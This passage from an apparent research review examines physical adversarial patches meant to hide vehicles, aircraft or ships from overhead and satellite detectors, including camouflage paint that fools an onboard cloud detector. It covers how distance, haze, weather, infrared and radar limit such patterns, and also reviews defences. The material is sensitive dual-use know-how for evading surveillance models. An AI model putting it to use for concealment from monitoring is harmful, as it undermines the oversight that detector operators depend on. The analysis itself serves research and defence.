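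The test used poor detectors, partly because the team spent only one to eight hours training each. The xView version had an mAP of 0.05, compared with 0.22 for the xView competition organisers' published baseline and 0.28 for the winning entry. The version not trained on overhead images scored 0.00. Hartnett and colleagues reasonably argue that many real users would also rely on lightly adapted models, but a patch designed against a poor detector may exploit faults that have little to do with vehicles.

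Only one of the eight patches was randomly varied during its design, and only in size. None had the variation in angle and brightness that EOT normally includes.

The team also judged the frames by eye and didn't publish confidence scores for the jeep, so a patch that lowered the jeep's score from 0.90 to 0.67 would have looked like a complete failure. Du and colleagues would have recorded the same drop as an OSR of about 0.74, the value they found for the white car in the car park.

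### Why the outcomes differed

Du and colleagues designed each patch at roughly its printed size, but Hartnett and colleagues printed a square patch at about one-fortieth of its designed width. The patch was 160 pixels wide, which is 48 metres in xView images, where a pixel covers 30 cm. They printed it 1.22 metres wide.

The drone's distance also changed the printed patch's size in the image. If the drone's camera had a field of view of 70 degrees, a frame taken from 400 feet would span about 171 metres, and the printed sheet would be about 14 pixels wide. It would span its original 160 pixels only if the drone descended to about 10 metres. Only one patch had been randomly resized, and only between half and double its original size. In a separate software test, shrinking a patch by about a tenth was enough to cancel its effect.

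This mismatch is probably the main reason for the failure, as Hartnett and colleagues also suspect. It would explain why the patterns worked in the close-up photographs but not in the drone footage. Height alone is a less convincing explanation, because the drone also filmed while climbing and descending, and at least one published close-range frame shows no effect.

The location seems to have mattered less. Du and colleagues filmed at the sites they had designed for, an advantage the desert patches lacked. But a desert patch worked when software pasted it into the footage, so unfamiliar surroundings can't be the whole problem.

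The type of detector is also an unlikely cause. In the software tests by Lian and colleagues, patches on aircraft fooled Faster R-CNN more easily than YOLOv3, the model that Du and colleagues attacked.

The goals also differed. The desert patches work by attracting false detections, and Hartnett and colleagues put them on the jeep mainly to film them against many backgrounds. Their test is therefore good evidence that a pattern designed at the wrong scale fails outdoors, but weak evidence about a roof patch designed to hide a car and printed at the right size. Hartnett and colleagues don't rule out a successful physical attack, but they suspect that patches that work in a wide range of conditions would be very hard to make, even with far more resources.

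### Model aircraft

Nobody in these five studies put a pattern on a full-size aircraft. In the first of two tests of their AP-PA patches, Lian and colleagues photographed the patches and then used software to place the photographs on aircraft in an image from a public collection. This tests whether the pattern still works after the camera changes its colours and detail, but the patches and aircraft were never photographed together. The detector's confidence for some aircraft fell from nearly 1 to 0.

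For the second test, they photographed model aircraft carrying patches from several angles and distances. They report that the attack worked on most of them, but they give example pictures and no success rate. They had kept their patches to 50 by 50 pixels because they expected simple patterns to lose less in printing and photography, but they did not print a more detailed version to check.

Guo and colleagues tested ColorFD on four alloy model aircraft, including a Boeing 777 and an Airbus A380. They cut the squares from paper in 75 colours and stuck them on by hand at the positions the search had found. The paper didn't match the digital colours exactly, and the curved surfaces shifted some squares slightly, but YOLOv5u still missed every patched aircraft.

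The method's success on all four aircraft is encouraging for the attacker, but the sample is very small. A method that worked only half the time would still succeed on all four in one test out of 16. The camera also stayed in one position and at one angle, which suits a method whose squares are designed for a particular view.

Scale models can reproduce the apparent size of a distant aircraft. At 1:400, the scale that Mei and colleagues used in their later benchmark, a model looks as large from 1 metre as the real aircraft does from 400 metres. But the camera can also record small details of the print that would disappear at a real airfield.

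### Training a detector to resist

Wang and colleagues printed patches to test ARMOR, their method for training detectors to withstand them. They started with a YOLOv3 car detector and the side-street images of Du and colleagues. ARMOR has three phases:

1. Train the detector on the site's images in the ordinary way, with simulated weather added.
2. Paint everything outside the boxes around the cars black, put a patch of random pixels on each car, and train again. The network has to recognise cars from the cars themselves, even with part of the roof covered.
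3. Mix the original backgrounds back in.

The third and last phase is necessary because a network trained on blacked-out images starts to report cars wherever an image isn't black. Its average precision on clean images was only 0.64 after the second phase, and the third phase brought it back to 1.00.

The next table gives the average confidence for real cars. The attacker uses the undefended detector as the substitute for designing the transfer patch, so that detector's two software results are the same.

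| Detector | No patch | Transfer patch, software | Defence-aware patch, software | Transfer patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary training on the site | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

ARMOR lost 0.30 of its confidence against the defence-aware patch, while the detector with ordinary training lost 0.82. The other defences, including compressing the image and trying to find and mask the patch, ended between 0.14 and 0.30.

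Most of the gain in confidence under the defence-aware attack came from the black backgrounds. Random patches alone raised confidence from 0.14 to 0.25, and adding the black backgrounds raised it to 0.59.

The detector can miss some cars even though the average score of 0.62 is above the usual threshold of 0.5. The standard deviation was 0.20, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about 27% of the cars would fall below the threshold.

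Wang and colleagues also tried five changes to the defence-aware attack. The strongest version lowered the average to 0.48 by starting from random pixels instead of the finished transfer patch used in the original attack. Three of the other changes also strengthened the attack, but the team doesn't report combining them, so an attacker could probably lower the average further.

ARMOR also resisted attacks in other settings. On drone images of a car park, its confidence was 0.73 with a transfer patch and 0.71 with a defence-aware one. With strips around the car, its confidence was 0.78, although it had been trained only with patches on roofs. But Du and colleagues had designed those strips against the undefended type of detector. Designing strips against ARMOR itself would have taken over 600 times as much computing as designing a roof patch, and the ARMOR team did not try it.

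The printed test is less rigorous than the software tests. Wang and colleagues put transfer patches on car roofs in the side-street set-up, but don't make clear whether they shot new footage. They report the same confidence scores for cars without patches as in the software test, so they probably didn't film the same cars with and without a patch. Some of the drop in confidence could come from differences between the cars or the light. They also never printed a defence-aware patch, so the evidence that ARMOR withstands an informed attacker comes entirely from software tests.

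Wang and colleagues tested motion blur with three palm-sized toy cars with pull-back motors, because driving real cars fast in a small space would have been dangerous. With patches on the roofs, ARMOR's confidence was 0.59, compared with 0.23 for the detector with ordinary training. Without patches, ARMOR scored 0.65 against 0.95. They suspect that ARMOR relies so heavily on the car's own appearance that it detects cars less reliably when blur changes it. If an operator's images are blurrier than the training set, ARMOR's confidence could drop for every car, whether or not anyone is attacking.

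## What distance, air and sunlight leave of a pattern

A pattern that is sharp in a drone image taken from 60 metres may cover only a few blurred pixels in a satellite image. The camera, the air and the light, none of which the attacker controls, determine how much of the pattern the satellite records.

### How much ground a pixel covers

For a camera pointing straight down, the ground sampling distance is

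GSD = height × pixel pitch ÷ focal length

The virtual drone camera in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* has a pixel pitch (the spacing of the pixels on the sensor) of 4.82 micrometres and a focal length of 3.43 millimetres. From 40 metres up, each pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground. From 500 km, each would cover about 700 metres. A longer focal length magnifies the scene more, but to bring that down to 30 cm with the same sensor, a satellite would need a telescope with a focal length of about 8 metres.

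Magnification alone isn't enough, because light spreads slightly as it passes through the telescope's opening, and points that are too close together merge into one blob. The smallest separation on the ground that the telescope can resolve is about

1.22 × λ × H ÷ D

where λ is the wavelength of the light, H is the height and D is the diameter of the opening. For green light (550 nanometres), a height of 500 km and an opening of 1 metre, this is 0.34 metres. With a 30 cm opening, which fits more easily on a small satellite, it is 1.1 metres. Software can resample an image to smaller pixels, but that adds no detail, so the pixel size in a product description may overstate what the camera recorded.

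The next table shows how large the printed roof patch (1.19 by 0.84 metres) and the 20 cm strips of Du and colleagues would be in images with different pixel sizes.

| Ground covered by one pixel | Roof patch | Width of a strip |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 cm | 21 × 15 pixels | 3.6 pixels |
| 15 cm | 8 × 6 pixels | 1.3 pixels |
| 30 cm | 4 × 3 pixels | 0.7 pixels |
| 50 cm | 2.4 × 1.7 pixels | 0.4 pixels |
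| 3 m | 11% of one pixel | 0.07 pixels |
| 10 m | 1% of one pixel | 0.02 pixels |

At a resolution of 30 cm, each image pixel blends about 2,900 pixels of the roof patch's design. At 10 metres, replacing a black sheet with a white one would change the pixel's value by about 1% of the full range. But a car fills less than a tenth of the pixel, so a detector couldn't find it even without a patch. Images that coarse are useful for finding large ships, and a patch for a ship could be much bigger.

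### Why fine detail goes first

A pixel records one brightness per colour band for its whole square of ground. If black and white stripes 10 cm wide cross a 30 cm pixel, the sensor records grey. If the stripes are 3 metres wide, most pixels fall entirely inside one stripe and record its colour.

For stripes that shade smoothly from light to dark and repeat every P metres, a pixel of width w keeps this share of the contrast:

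sin(πw/P) ÷ (πw/P)

The telescope's blur then removes more. These are the values for a 30 cm pixel and a perfect 1-metre telescope at 500 km in green light:

| Stripes repeat every | Contrast left by the pixel alone | Contrast left by pixel and telescope |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 98% | 87% |
| 1.2 m | 90% | 64% |
| 60 cm | 64% | 28% |
| 40 cm | 30% | 6% |
| 30 cm | 0% | 0% |

A real telescope does somewhat worse, because it vibrates, moves along its orbit and is never perfectly focused. Stripes that repeat more often than every two pixels also appear at the wrong size. The 40 cm stripes, with what little contrast they keep, would appear to repeat every 1.2 metres. A patch 1.2 metres wide has room for only two repeats of the 60 cm stripes, so nearly all of its optimised pattern would be faint or gone.

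*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals* deals with this during the design. It calculates how many design pixels fall across one image pixel,

ρ = R × GSD ÷ s

where R is the number of design pixels along one side and s is the length of that side in metres. It then smooths away any detail that the camera couldn't record. Its own decal has 256 design pixels across 2 metres, so at a GSD of 5.6 cm, ρ is 7.2. For Du's roof patch in a 30 cm satellite image, ρ would be about 50.

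Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, try to prevent the loss by building patches from larger blocks of colour. Their software repeatedly groups neighbouring pixels into single-colour regions as it optimises the patch. In software tests against YOLOv2 on photographs of people, two of these patches lowered average precision to 22% and 16%, compared with 25% for the well-known pattern by Thys and colleagues. Grouping the pixels only after optimisation gave 31%, so an attacker does better to group them during optimisation than to simplify a finished pattern.

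They also showed the patches on a screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities and moved the camera from 2 to 9 metres away. The patches generally had less effect at greater distances, but some curves had large spikes. Results this erratic over 7 metres give little basis for extrapolating a short-range curve to orbit.

### A pattern can fail while it is still easy to see

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* measures the effect of height in rendered city scenes. Its decals lie on vehicles, and its main target is a segmentation model, SegFormer-B0. An attack succeeds if the area that the model marks no longer matches the vehicle well enough. When the camera looked almost straight down, the success rates were:

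| Camera height | Attack success | Width of the 2 m decal |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% | 75 to 47 pixels |
| 30–40 m | 18% | 47 to 36 pixels |
| 40–50 m | 7% | 36 to 28 pixels |
| 50–63 m | 4% | 28 to 23 pixels |

The attack almost stopped working while the decal was still at least 23 pixels wide. In a satellite image at 30 cm resolution, the decal would be fewer than 7 pixels wide. The test results are rough because each height band contains only 55 to 68 usable views, all of the same three vehicles, and they are for one segmentation model. The adversarial decals barely affected the study's four object detectors, raising the attack's success rate by at most 2.6 percentage points over an ordinary printed design of the same size.

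Hartnett and colleagues' printed patch was about 40 times narrower than designed, but they found in software that a far smaller change of scale can stop an attack. They took an image in which a digital patch worked and shrank the patch to 89.5% of its size, and the effect disappeared. It also disappeared when they left the patch alone and resized the image around it. They tried six resizing methods and showed the one that did the least damage.

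At 89.5% the patch was still at least 143 pixels wide, so a shortage of pixels can't explain the failure. The pattern seems to have depended on being exactly the right size. Varying the size while designing the patch can reduce this problem, although Hartnett and colleagues tried that and saw no improvement. The test also covered only one example and used a poorly trained detector.

Tilting a satellite changes the scale by more than this. When it looks 30 degrees from vertical, a sheet lying on flat ground appears at about 87% of the length it would have from directly overhead in one direction and 75% in the other. Ground software usually fits the image to a map grid, which restores the sheet's proportions but not the lost detail. An onboard detector that works on raw images would process the distorted version.

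### How large the pattern would have to be

The software shrank Du's roof patch when pasting it onto cars in the training images, so the patch certainly doesn't need a separate 30 cm image pixel for each of the 200 by 160 pixels in its design. That would require a patch measuring 60 by 48 metres.

Tests by Bagley and colleagues suggest a smaller minimum. They made patches with 500 to 4,000 regions of colour. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 regions had little effect, and adding more than that didn't help. A thousand regions form a grid of roughly 32 by 32, which would be about 9.5 metres wide with one 30 cm pixel per region, or 19 metres with two pixels across each region. The threshold comes from a detector of people in ordinary photographs, so it gives only a rough idea of the size needed in satellite images.

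A car can't carry a sheet that large, but a ship or an airfield might. Adhikari and colleagues hid aircraft by digitally adding patches a fifth as wide and tall as the aircraft's bounding box, and argued that such patches are more practical than camouflage nets. For an airliner 60 metres long and wide, the patch would be 12 metres square, or 40 pixels across at 30 cm per pixel, which is probably enough. But a large airliner's fuselage is only about 6 metres wide, so the patch would have to extend over the wings. Adhikari and colleagues listed a test with real patches on recordings of aircraft as future work.

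Czaja and colleagues simulated even bigger patterns on real satellite images. They placed a square 30 to 50 metres wide, made of plain half-metre elements, in the middle of each scene. The target was a classifier that gives a whole scene one of 63 labels, such as "hospital" or "crop field". The next table shows how often the classifier returned the label the attacker wanted.

| Width of the square | Designed on one image of the place | Designed on four images |
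|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 11.9% | 31.3% |
| 40 m | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| 50 m | 19.2% | 53.1% |

Larger squares did better, and so did squares that covered more pixels. It is less clear that designing on four images made the pattern work on new days, because Czaja and colleagues describe measuring success over the whole sequence of images, which would include the design images. In the shortest sequences, which had eight images, a pattern that worked on every design image and no others would score 12.5% with one design image and 50% with four, close to the figures in the table.

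The classifier made some kind of mistake much more often, on 38% to 67% of the images. But an opaque square 50 metres wide can hide the building that gives a scene its label, and the study has no plain or random square for comparison.

Large areas of plain colour avoid much of this problem because they have no fine detail to lose. At a resolution of 30 cm per pixel, a plain square 3 metres wide covers about 10 by 10 pixels, and only those near its edges mix with the surroundings. Guo and colleagues used this kind of pattern, putting four coloured squares on each aircraft. The almost uniform strips that Woo and Lee tested also kept their effect in simulated weather, with an AORR of 0.532, compared with 0.107 for random strips. However, these strips are too narrow for a satellite to resolve.

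A pattern of large painted blocks could therefore show up more or less intact in a satellite image. But it would look a lot like ordinary camouflage, and the attacker would have to show that the computed colours work better than arbitrary ones.

### What haze does to contrast

A simple model of how the air changes what the satellite measures is

apparent reflectance ≈ path term + transmittance × surface reflectance

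Surface reflectance is the share of incoming light that a surface reflects. Transmittance is the share of light that gets through the air, and the path term is sunlight that reaches the camera by scattering in the air, without touching the target.

Suppose a pattern has light areas that reflect 60% of the light and dark areas that reflect 10%. The values for the air here are illustrative:

| | Light areas | Dark areas | Difference |
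|---|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Clear air (path 0.03, transmittance 0.85) | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Haze (path 0.15, transmittance 0.55) | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

Haze cuts the difference almost in half, but if it is uniform, software can reverse the calculation. For the light areas, (0.48 − 0.15) ÷ 0.55 gives 0.60 again. A simple contrast stretch, which spreads the values in an image over the full brightness range, does much the same without needing any data about the air. Haze also changes colours, because air molecules scatter blue light about four times as strongly as red, but software can correct each colour band separately. Uniform haze alone is therefore a weak defence against a bold pattern.

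The correction can't undo blur, because rescaling a pixel doesn't separate colours that have already mixed in it. It also amplifies random sensor noise. Dividing by a transmittance of 0.55 turns a measurement error of 0.01 into 0.018, which is small compared with a difference of 0.50 between black and white but may hide a difference of 0.02 between two shades. Haze also scatters light from bright ground nearby into the pixels of a dark pattern. The amount varies from place to place, so subtracting one number from the whole image doesn't remove it.

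Thin cloud is harder to correct, because its thickness changes from pixel to pixel. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, used this to attack scene classifiers. They add a computed cloud to an image with

new image = clear image × (1 − M) + cloud × M

where M is the thickness of the cloud at each pixel, from 0 to 1. This has the same form as the haze model, with 1 − M as the transmittance and cloud × M as the path term. The software then adjusts the shape, position and thickness of the cloud until the classifier gives the wrong label.

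Nobody can arrange real clouds this way, so the method only works for someone who can edit the image file. It also suggests that thin cloud in certain places can change a model's output without any attacker, which makes it hard to predict how a printed pattern will perform on a partly cloudy day. Thick cloud makes the pattern irrelevant because it also hides the target.

### Print, dirt and sunlight

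Printing also changes a pattern's colours, before the atmosphere has any effect. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals*, researchers printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and the average chroma, a measure of how vivid a colour is, fell from 60.1 to 32.7. *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) also found that a printed patch looked less saturated in a photograph than in the original file. In software, digital patches and simple imitations of printed ones performed about equally well at the same positions, which didn't match what the researchers had seen with real prints. This mismatch is a reason to be careful with any simulation of light and colour, including the ones below.

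A sheet left outdoors for weeks gets dirty and fades. If dust with a reflectance of 0.3 evenly covers a fifth of it, the light areas drop from 0.60 to 0.54 and the dark areas rise from 0.10 to 0.14, so the difference falls from 0.50 to 0.40. An even layer acts like haze and is just as easy to correct. Patchy dirt adds another pattern, and inks that fade at different rates change the colours relative to one another. Neither Du and colleagues nor Hartnett and colleagues report how their prints aged.

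The height of the sun affects both light and shadows. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a flat roof receives about half as much direct sunlight as when it is overhead, and a car 1.5 metres tall casts a shadow 2.6 metres long. At 60 degrees, the shadow is still 0.9 metres long. If the sun shines from one side of the car, the shadow covers the whole strip on the other side, while the strip facing the sun stays bright. The optimisation didn't include this uneven lighting. Woo and Lee acknowledge that their weather tests leave out moving shadows and partial covering by buildings or trees.

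Shade that covers a whole car evenly seems to be less of a problem for the attacks. In Du's side street, the roof patch worked about as well in shade as in sun on one car and better in shade on the other. The rendered scenes in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* suggest something similar. Attack success was 17% in the morning, 12% at midday and 11% in the evening, so it varied much less than it did with camera height. But all of those scenes had clear weather.

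The viewing angle mattered more. Success fell from 29% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to 17% at 20 to 30 degrees, 4% at 40 to 50 degrees, and zero beyond 60 degrees. Part of the drop is due to foreshortening, since a flat sheet looks half as long at 60 degrees, and part is due to the optimiser using only views within 8 degrees of vertical. An attacker who expected tilted views could include them in the optimisation, but this would probably weaken the pattern when seen from directly above.

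Czaja and colleagues used only satellite images taken in easier conditions, within 30 degrees of vertical, with less than 20% cloud and the sun at least 60 degrees high. In London the sun gets that high only around noon near midsummer, and in December it reaches just 15 degrees. Their success rates therefore don't apply to a northern port in winter.

### Simulated weather in the design

Du and colleagues and Woo and Lee both tried to prepare patches for bad weather by simulating it during optimisation. In the next table, "plain" patches were designed with random changes of size, angle, brightness and contrast, and "weather" patches were designed with those changes plus simulated weather. A stronger attack has a higher AORR and a lower mAP.

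| Pattern and test images | AORR, plain | AORR, weather | mAP, plain | mAP, weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du, side street, roof, clear | 0.712 | 0.602 | – | – |
| Du, side street, roof, weather | 0.615 | 0.558 | – | – |
| Du, car park, roof, clear | 0.878 | 0.856 | – | – |
| Du, car park, roof, weather | 0.768 | 0.693 | – | – |
| Woo and Lee, roof, clear | 0.726 | 0.538 | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| Woo and Lee, roof, weather | 0.641 | 0.544 | 7.1% | 6.4% |
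| Woo and Lee, around the car, clear | 0.855 | 0.794 | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| Woo and Lee, around the car, weather | 0.780 | 0.718 | 9.5% | 6.6% |
| Woo and Lee, two sides, clear | 0.674 | 0.665 | 10.9% | 5.5% |
| Woo and Lee, two sides, weather | 0.624 | 0.594 | 13.5% | 12.3% |

Simulating weather while designing the patch made it weaker, as measured by AORR, in all ten comparisons, even when the test images included weather. Woo and Lee suggest that fog, rain and large changes of brightness push the pattern towards conflicting designs, so the optimiser produces a blander one. They conclude that simulated weather is unnecessary for designing effective patches.

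But in all six comparisons, the patches designed with weather lowered mAP more than those designed without it. Unlike AORR, mAP also counts false alarms and badly placed boxes, so the patches designed with weather may have caused more of these errors. This is a guess, because Woo and Lee don't break down the mAP figures. The gaps are also small, between 0.7 and 5.3 points, and all the patches brought mAP far below the 56.2% for clear images without patches. AORR is probably the better measure for someone who wants to hide one car, but the evidence against including weather in the design is less one-sided than the conclusion suggests.

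The simulation is a poor match for a satellite's view. Du and colleagues used a software library made for road images. In Woo and Lee's version, the software picks one of seven options at random: brighter, darker, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change. It draws rain as slanted streaks 20 pixels long and fog as overlapping white circles. Streaks of rain aren't visible from a satellite, and the clouds that bring the rain would usually block its view. These results are therefore weak evidence about a design that uses the haze model above with realistic values for the air.

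Simulated weather also lowered the detector's mAP on images without patches, from 56.2% in clear conditions to 34.2%. In bad weather a car may go undetected whether or not it has a patch, so a test that doesn't include cars without patches would overstate the patch's effect.

### Passes the attacker doesn't choose

A field team can film in good light and repeat a shot that goes wrong, but someone hiding a ship has to accept whatever light, haze, cloud and viewing angle there is when the satellite passes. Orbits are predictable, so the owner may know roughly when a particular satellite will pass and could cover the deck just before. But many satellites can tilt to photograph areas to the side of their path, and the operator decides what to photograph.

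Satellites also photograph the same place repeatedly, and a pattern that fools a classifier in one image may fail in the next. Czaja and colleagues show a pattern in the middle of a scene with a helipad. The classifier labelled the image used to design the pattern "office building", but it correctly labelled a second, very similar image "helipad". The images in their dataset also don't line up exactly, so the pattern lands in a slightly different place each time.

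How much repeated looks help the operator depends on whether their outcomes are independent. Suppose a pattern hides a ship on 80% of passes. If the passes are independent, the chance that the ship stays hidden for five of them is 0.8⁵, or 33%. But if the outcome depends only on whether the pattern suits this detector and this ship, the pattern has an 80% chance of working every time and a 20% chance of never working, so the chance of staying hidden for five passes is still 80%.

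Reality is probably somewhere in between. For example, there might be an 80% chance that the pattern suits the ship and the detector. If it does, it would work on 95% of passes, and if it doesn't, on 20%. The average success rate for a single pass would still be 80%.

| Number of passes | Independent failures | Partly linked failures | Fully linked failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
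| 5 | 33% | 62% | 80% |
| 10 | 11% | 48% | 80% |
| 20 | 1% | 29% | 80% |

Three patterns that would get the same score in a test with one image per ship could give a ship anything from a 1% to an 80% chance of staying hidden through 20 passes.

Cloud, haze and viewing angle change between passes, which makes the failures more independent. They are still correlated because the detector, the ship's colour and the quay stay the same. The time of day often stays the same too, because many Earth-observing satellites cross a given place at about the same local time on every visit. Du's field results suggest that the target also matters a lot. In the car park, one car kept 75% of its objectness score with the roof patch and another kept only 21%.

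*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* calculates its margins of error by vehicle because its 2,534 test views cover only three vehicles.

The number of satellite passes on which an attacker must evade detection depends on the attacker's goal. A smuggler who unloads overnight may need to evade it on only one pass, while a navy hiding a ship in port for a month must do so on every pass, and a single detection may prompt an analyst to re-examine earlier images. A large pattern that stays in place also gives the operator many chances to notice the pattern itself, which Van Etten found was often easier to detect than the vehicle under it.

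If the failures are linked, taking more pictures with the same camera and running them through the same detector won't help much. The operator would gain more by running a different detector on the images, or by using a sensor that doesn't depend on visible colour.

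## Infrared, multispectral and radar sensors

Most adversarial patterns are made of red, green and blue values chosen to mislead a model that takes those three colours as input. Many satellites record other signals, such as total brightness in one broad band, near infrared, heat or microwave echoes. These depend on different surface properties, so a pattern that stands out in a colour photograph may be faint or missing in images made from them.

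### Two inks that look alike

Suppose a pattern uses a red ink and a blue ink that reflect these shares of the light. The numbers are illustrative, and the broad band is the unweighted average of the three colours.

| | Blue | Green | Red | One broad band | Near infrared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ink | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Blue ink | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.63 |

The inks are easy to distinguish with a colour camera because they differ by 0.53 in the red band alone. The difference is only 0.01 on a panchromatic sensor, which records one number for all visible light, and 0.02 in near infrared, just beyond visible red.

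The broad panchromatic band matters for colour images too. Many high-resolution satellites record colour in pixels about four times as wide as the panchromatic ones, and software then combines the two. In a 30 cm colour image made this way, the colour comes from pixels 1.2 metres wide, each larger than the whole roof patch from the 2021 car study. The satellite would record only the patch's light and dark areas at 30 cm.

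In *Physics-Based Adversarial Attack on Near-Infrared Human Detector for Nighttime Surveillance Camera Systems*, Niu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured the reflectance of dyed cloth. It varied widely across the cloth in visible light but was almost uniform at 850 nanometres, in the near infrared, so brightly patterned clothes appeared plain and pale.

An attacker can restore the contrast by choosing materials instead of colours. Niu and colleagues used two kinds of tape, both available in black. Insulating tape looked dark in near infrared, while retro-reflective tape looked bright whatever its visible colour. The retro-reflective tape looks bright because a surveillance camera's lamp sits beside its lens and the tape returns light to its source. A satellite uses sunlight, which the tape would mostly send back towards the sun, so an attacker would need a different bright material.

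### Paint that looks like cloud

*Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector* (Du, Law and colleagues, 2021) is the closest case of an attack designed for an onboard model. It targets CloudScout, a network that ran on ESA's PhiSat-1 satellite. CloudScout labels a whole scene "cloudy" or "not cloudy" rather than detecting objects within it. The satellite discards scenes labelled cloudy, so a pattern that looks like cloud could keep everything around it from reaching the ground.

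The team attacked its own copy of the network, built from the published design, rather than the weights that flew on PhiSat-1. It trained the copy on images from the Sentinel-2A satellite, which records 13 bands. The network uses three of them: a violet-blue band meant for studying haze and coasts, ordinary blue, and near infrared. The copy was 95% accurate on test scenes.

To find out which patterns an attacker could paint, the team measured the reflectance of 80 exterior paints with a spectrometer, allowed for the spectrum of sunlight, and averaged the results over the 13 bands. The software could then give each pixel of the pattern only a weighted average of those paints:

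pixel = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₈₀c₈₀

Each c is one paint's list of 13 values, and the weights w are positive and add up to 1. Suppose there were only two paints, a white that reflects 0.85 in blue and 0.80 in near infrared, and a green that reflects 0.05 and 0.50. Equal parts would give 0.45 in blue and 0.65 in near infrared. No mixture could give 0.05 in blue and 0.80 in near infrared, even if that combination would help the attacker. The averaging rule is accurate for small areas of different paints side by side within one pixel, but only approximate for paints stirred together.

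The optimisation could also include two penalties. One kept each mixture close to a single real paint, similar to the printability penalty for visible colours. The other made the pattern resemble hills or desert in visible light. This resemblance partly conflicts with fooling the cloud detector, because the detector and the human eye both use blue light.

The next table gives the results for 400 clear test scenes, each with a pattern added by software.

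| Limits on the pattern | Scenes still labelled clear | Average "cloudy" confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 100% | 0.05 |
| Any reflectance allowed | 3% | 0.95 |
| Mixtures of the 80 paints | 12% | 0.83 |
| Mixtures close to a single paint | 19% | 0.75 |
| Close to a single paint, camouflaged as hills | 28% | 0.70 |
| Close to a single paint, camouflaged as desert | 37% | 0.61 |

Real paints weaken the attack, but it still works on most scenes. The comparison doesn't include a plain white square, which might do fairly well without any optimisation because white paint, like cloud, is bright in all three of the detector's bands.

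Du and colleagues measured the paints and computed everything else. They did not build the pattern, partly because they had no control over a satellite and partly because it would have been a square 2 km wide (100 by 100 pixels at 20 metres per pixel). Four smaller squares with the same total area were much less effective, leaving 62% of scenes labelled clear when they were close together and 87% when they were spread out. Du and colleagues point out that airports and solar farms can be larger than 4 km², but few attackers could paint one.

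Using more bands was the best defence. When the team trained a detector on all 13 bands and designed a new pattern against it, 96% of the clear scenes kept the right label. Making the three-band network larger helped much less, with 25% to 38% still labelled clear. The team suggests that it is harder to imitate cloud in 13 bands at once. One of Sentinel-2's bands also lies at a wavelength where water vapour absorbs nearly all the light travelling to and from the ground, so paint can't look bright in that band as high cloud can.

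### Patterns made of heat

A thermal camera records the long-wave infrared that a surface gives off because it is warm. The power emitted per square metre is

j = εσT⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvins, σ is a constant, and ε is the emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the material. Colour isn't in the formula, but it can affect T, because dark surfaces warm up more in the sun.

In *CDUPatch*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used the fact that dark colours warm more in sunlight to make one printed board work on both visible and thermal cameras. They estimate that black absorbs about 90% of sunlight and white about 20%. In strong sun and air at 20 °C, their formula gives about 110 °C for a black surface and 47 °C for a white one. It leaves out cooling by the air, so the real temperatures would be lower and closer together. They also state that solar radiation is present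 in all weather, but at night the formula gives both surfaces the same temperature, so the thermal pattern disappears.

In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) vary the material instead. At 27 °C, a ceramic with an emissivity of 0.90 gives off 413 watts per square metre, and coated aluminium with an emissivity of 0.15 gives off 69. At −3 °C the figures are 271 and 45, so the ratio stays at six to one. They argue that a pattern of such materials should work in any weather.

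This leaves out reflection, which can remove much of the contrast. A surface that emits little infrared reflects most of what arrives, and a flat sheet seen from above reflects the sky. Under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −13 °C, the gap between the two materials at 27 °C shrinks from 344 watts to 150. Under low cloud as warm as the sheet, the gap drops to zero. Huang and colleagues acknowledge reflections but expect emission to dominate when the object is warmer than its surroundings. They tested the patterns only in software. The attack succeeded 77.7% of the time against YOLOv5 on drone images, and 53.5% to 59.0% of the time, depending on the detector, in simulated snow, desert and night scenes.

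Blur is a bigger obstacle from orbit. It grows with wavelength, and thermal infrared's wavelength is about 10 micrometres, roughly 18 times that of green light. At this wavelength, a perfect 1-metre telescope at 500 km could at best separate points about 6 metres apart, so it would not resolve a thermal pattern on a car or most of the car's own detail.

### Why a radar image can't hold just any pixels

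Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and builds an image from their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) simulates a radar with a bandwidth of 591 MHz, enough to separate objects whose distances differ by about 25 cm. To separate objects along the flight path, the radar records echoes from many positions as it moves. The distance to each object changes slightly from pulse to pulse, which shifts the phase of its echo, and software uses these shifts to locate the object.

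The simulated radar has a wavelength of 3.1 cm, and its echoes depend on the shape, material and angle of surfaces. Ink hardly affects these properties, so a printed sheet would be nearly invisible to the radar.

In a SAR image, each object contributes to many echoes, and each pixel is calculated from many echoes. A small metal reflector therefore appears as a bright spot surrounded by fainter side lobes, never as a single bright pixel. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) contrasts this spread with freely chosen pixel changes. A pasted patch with sharp edges may not match any echo the radar could receive. Shadows also limit attacks, because the radar pulse never reaches the ground behind a tall object. Lemeire and colleagues point out that an earlier method placed reflectors in such shadows, where they could not return an echo.

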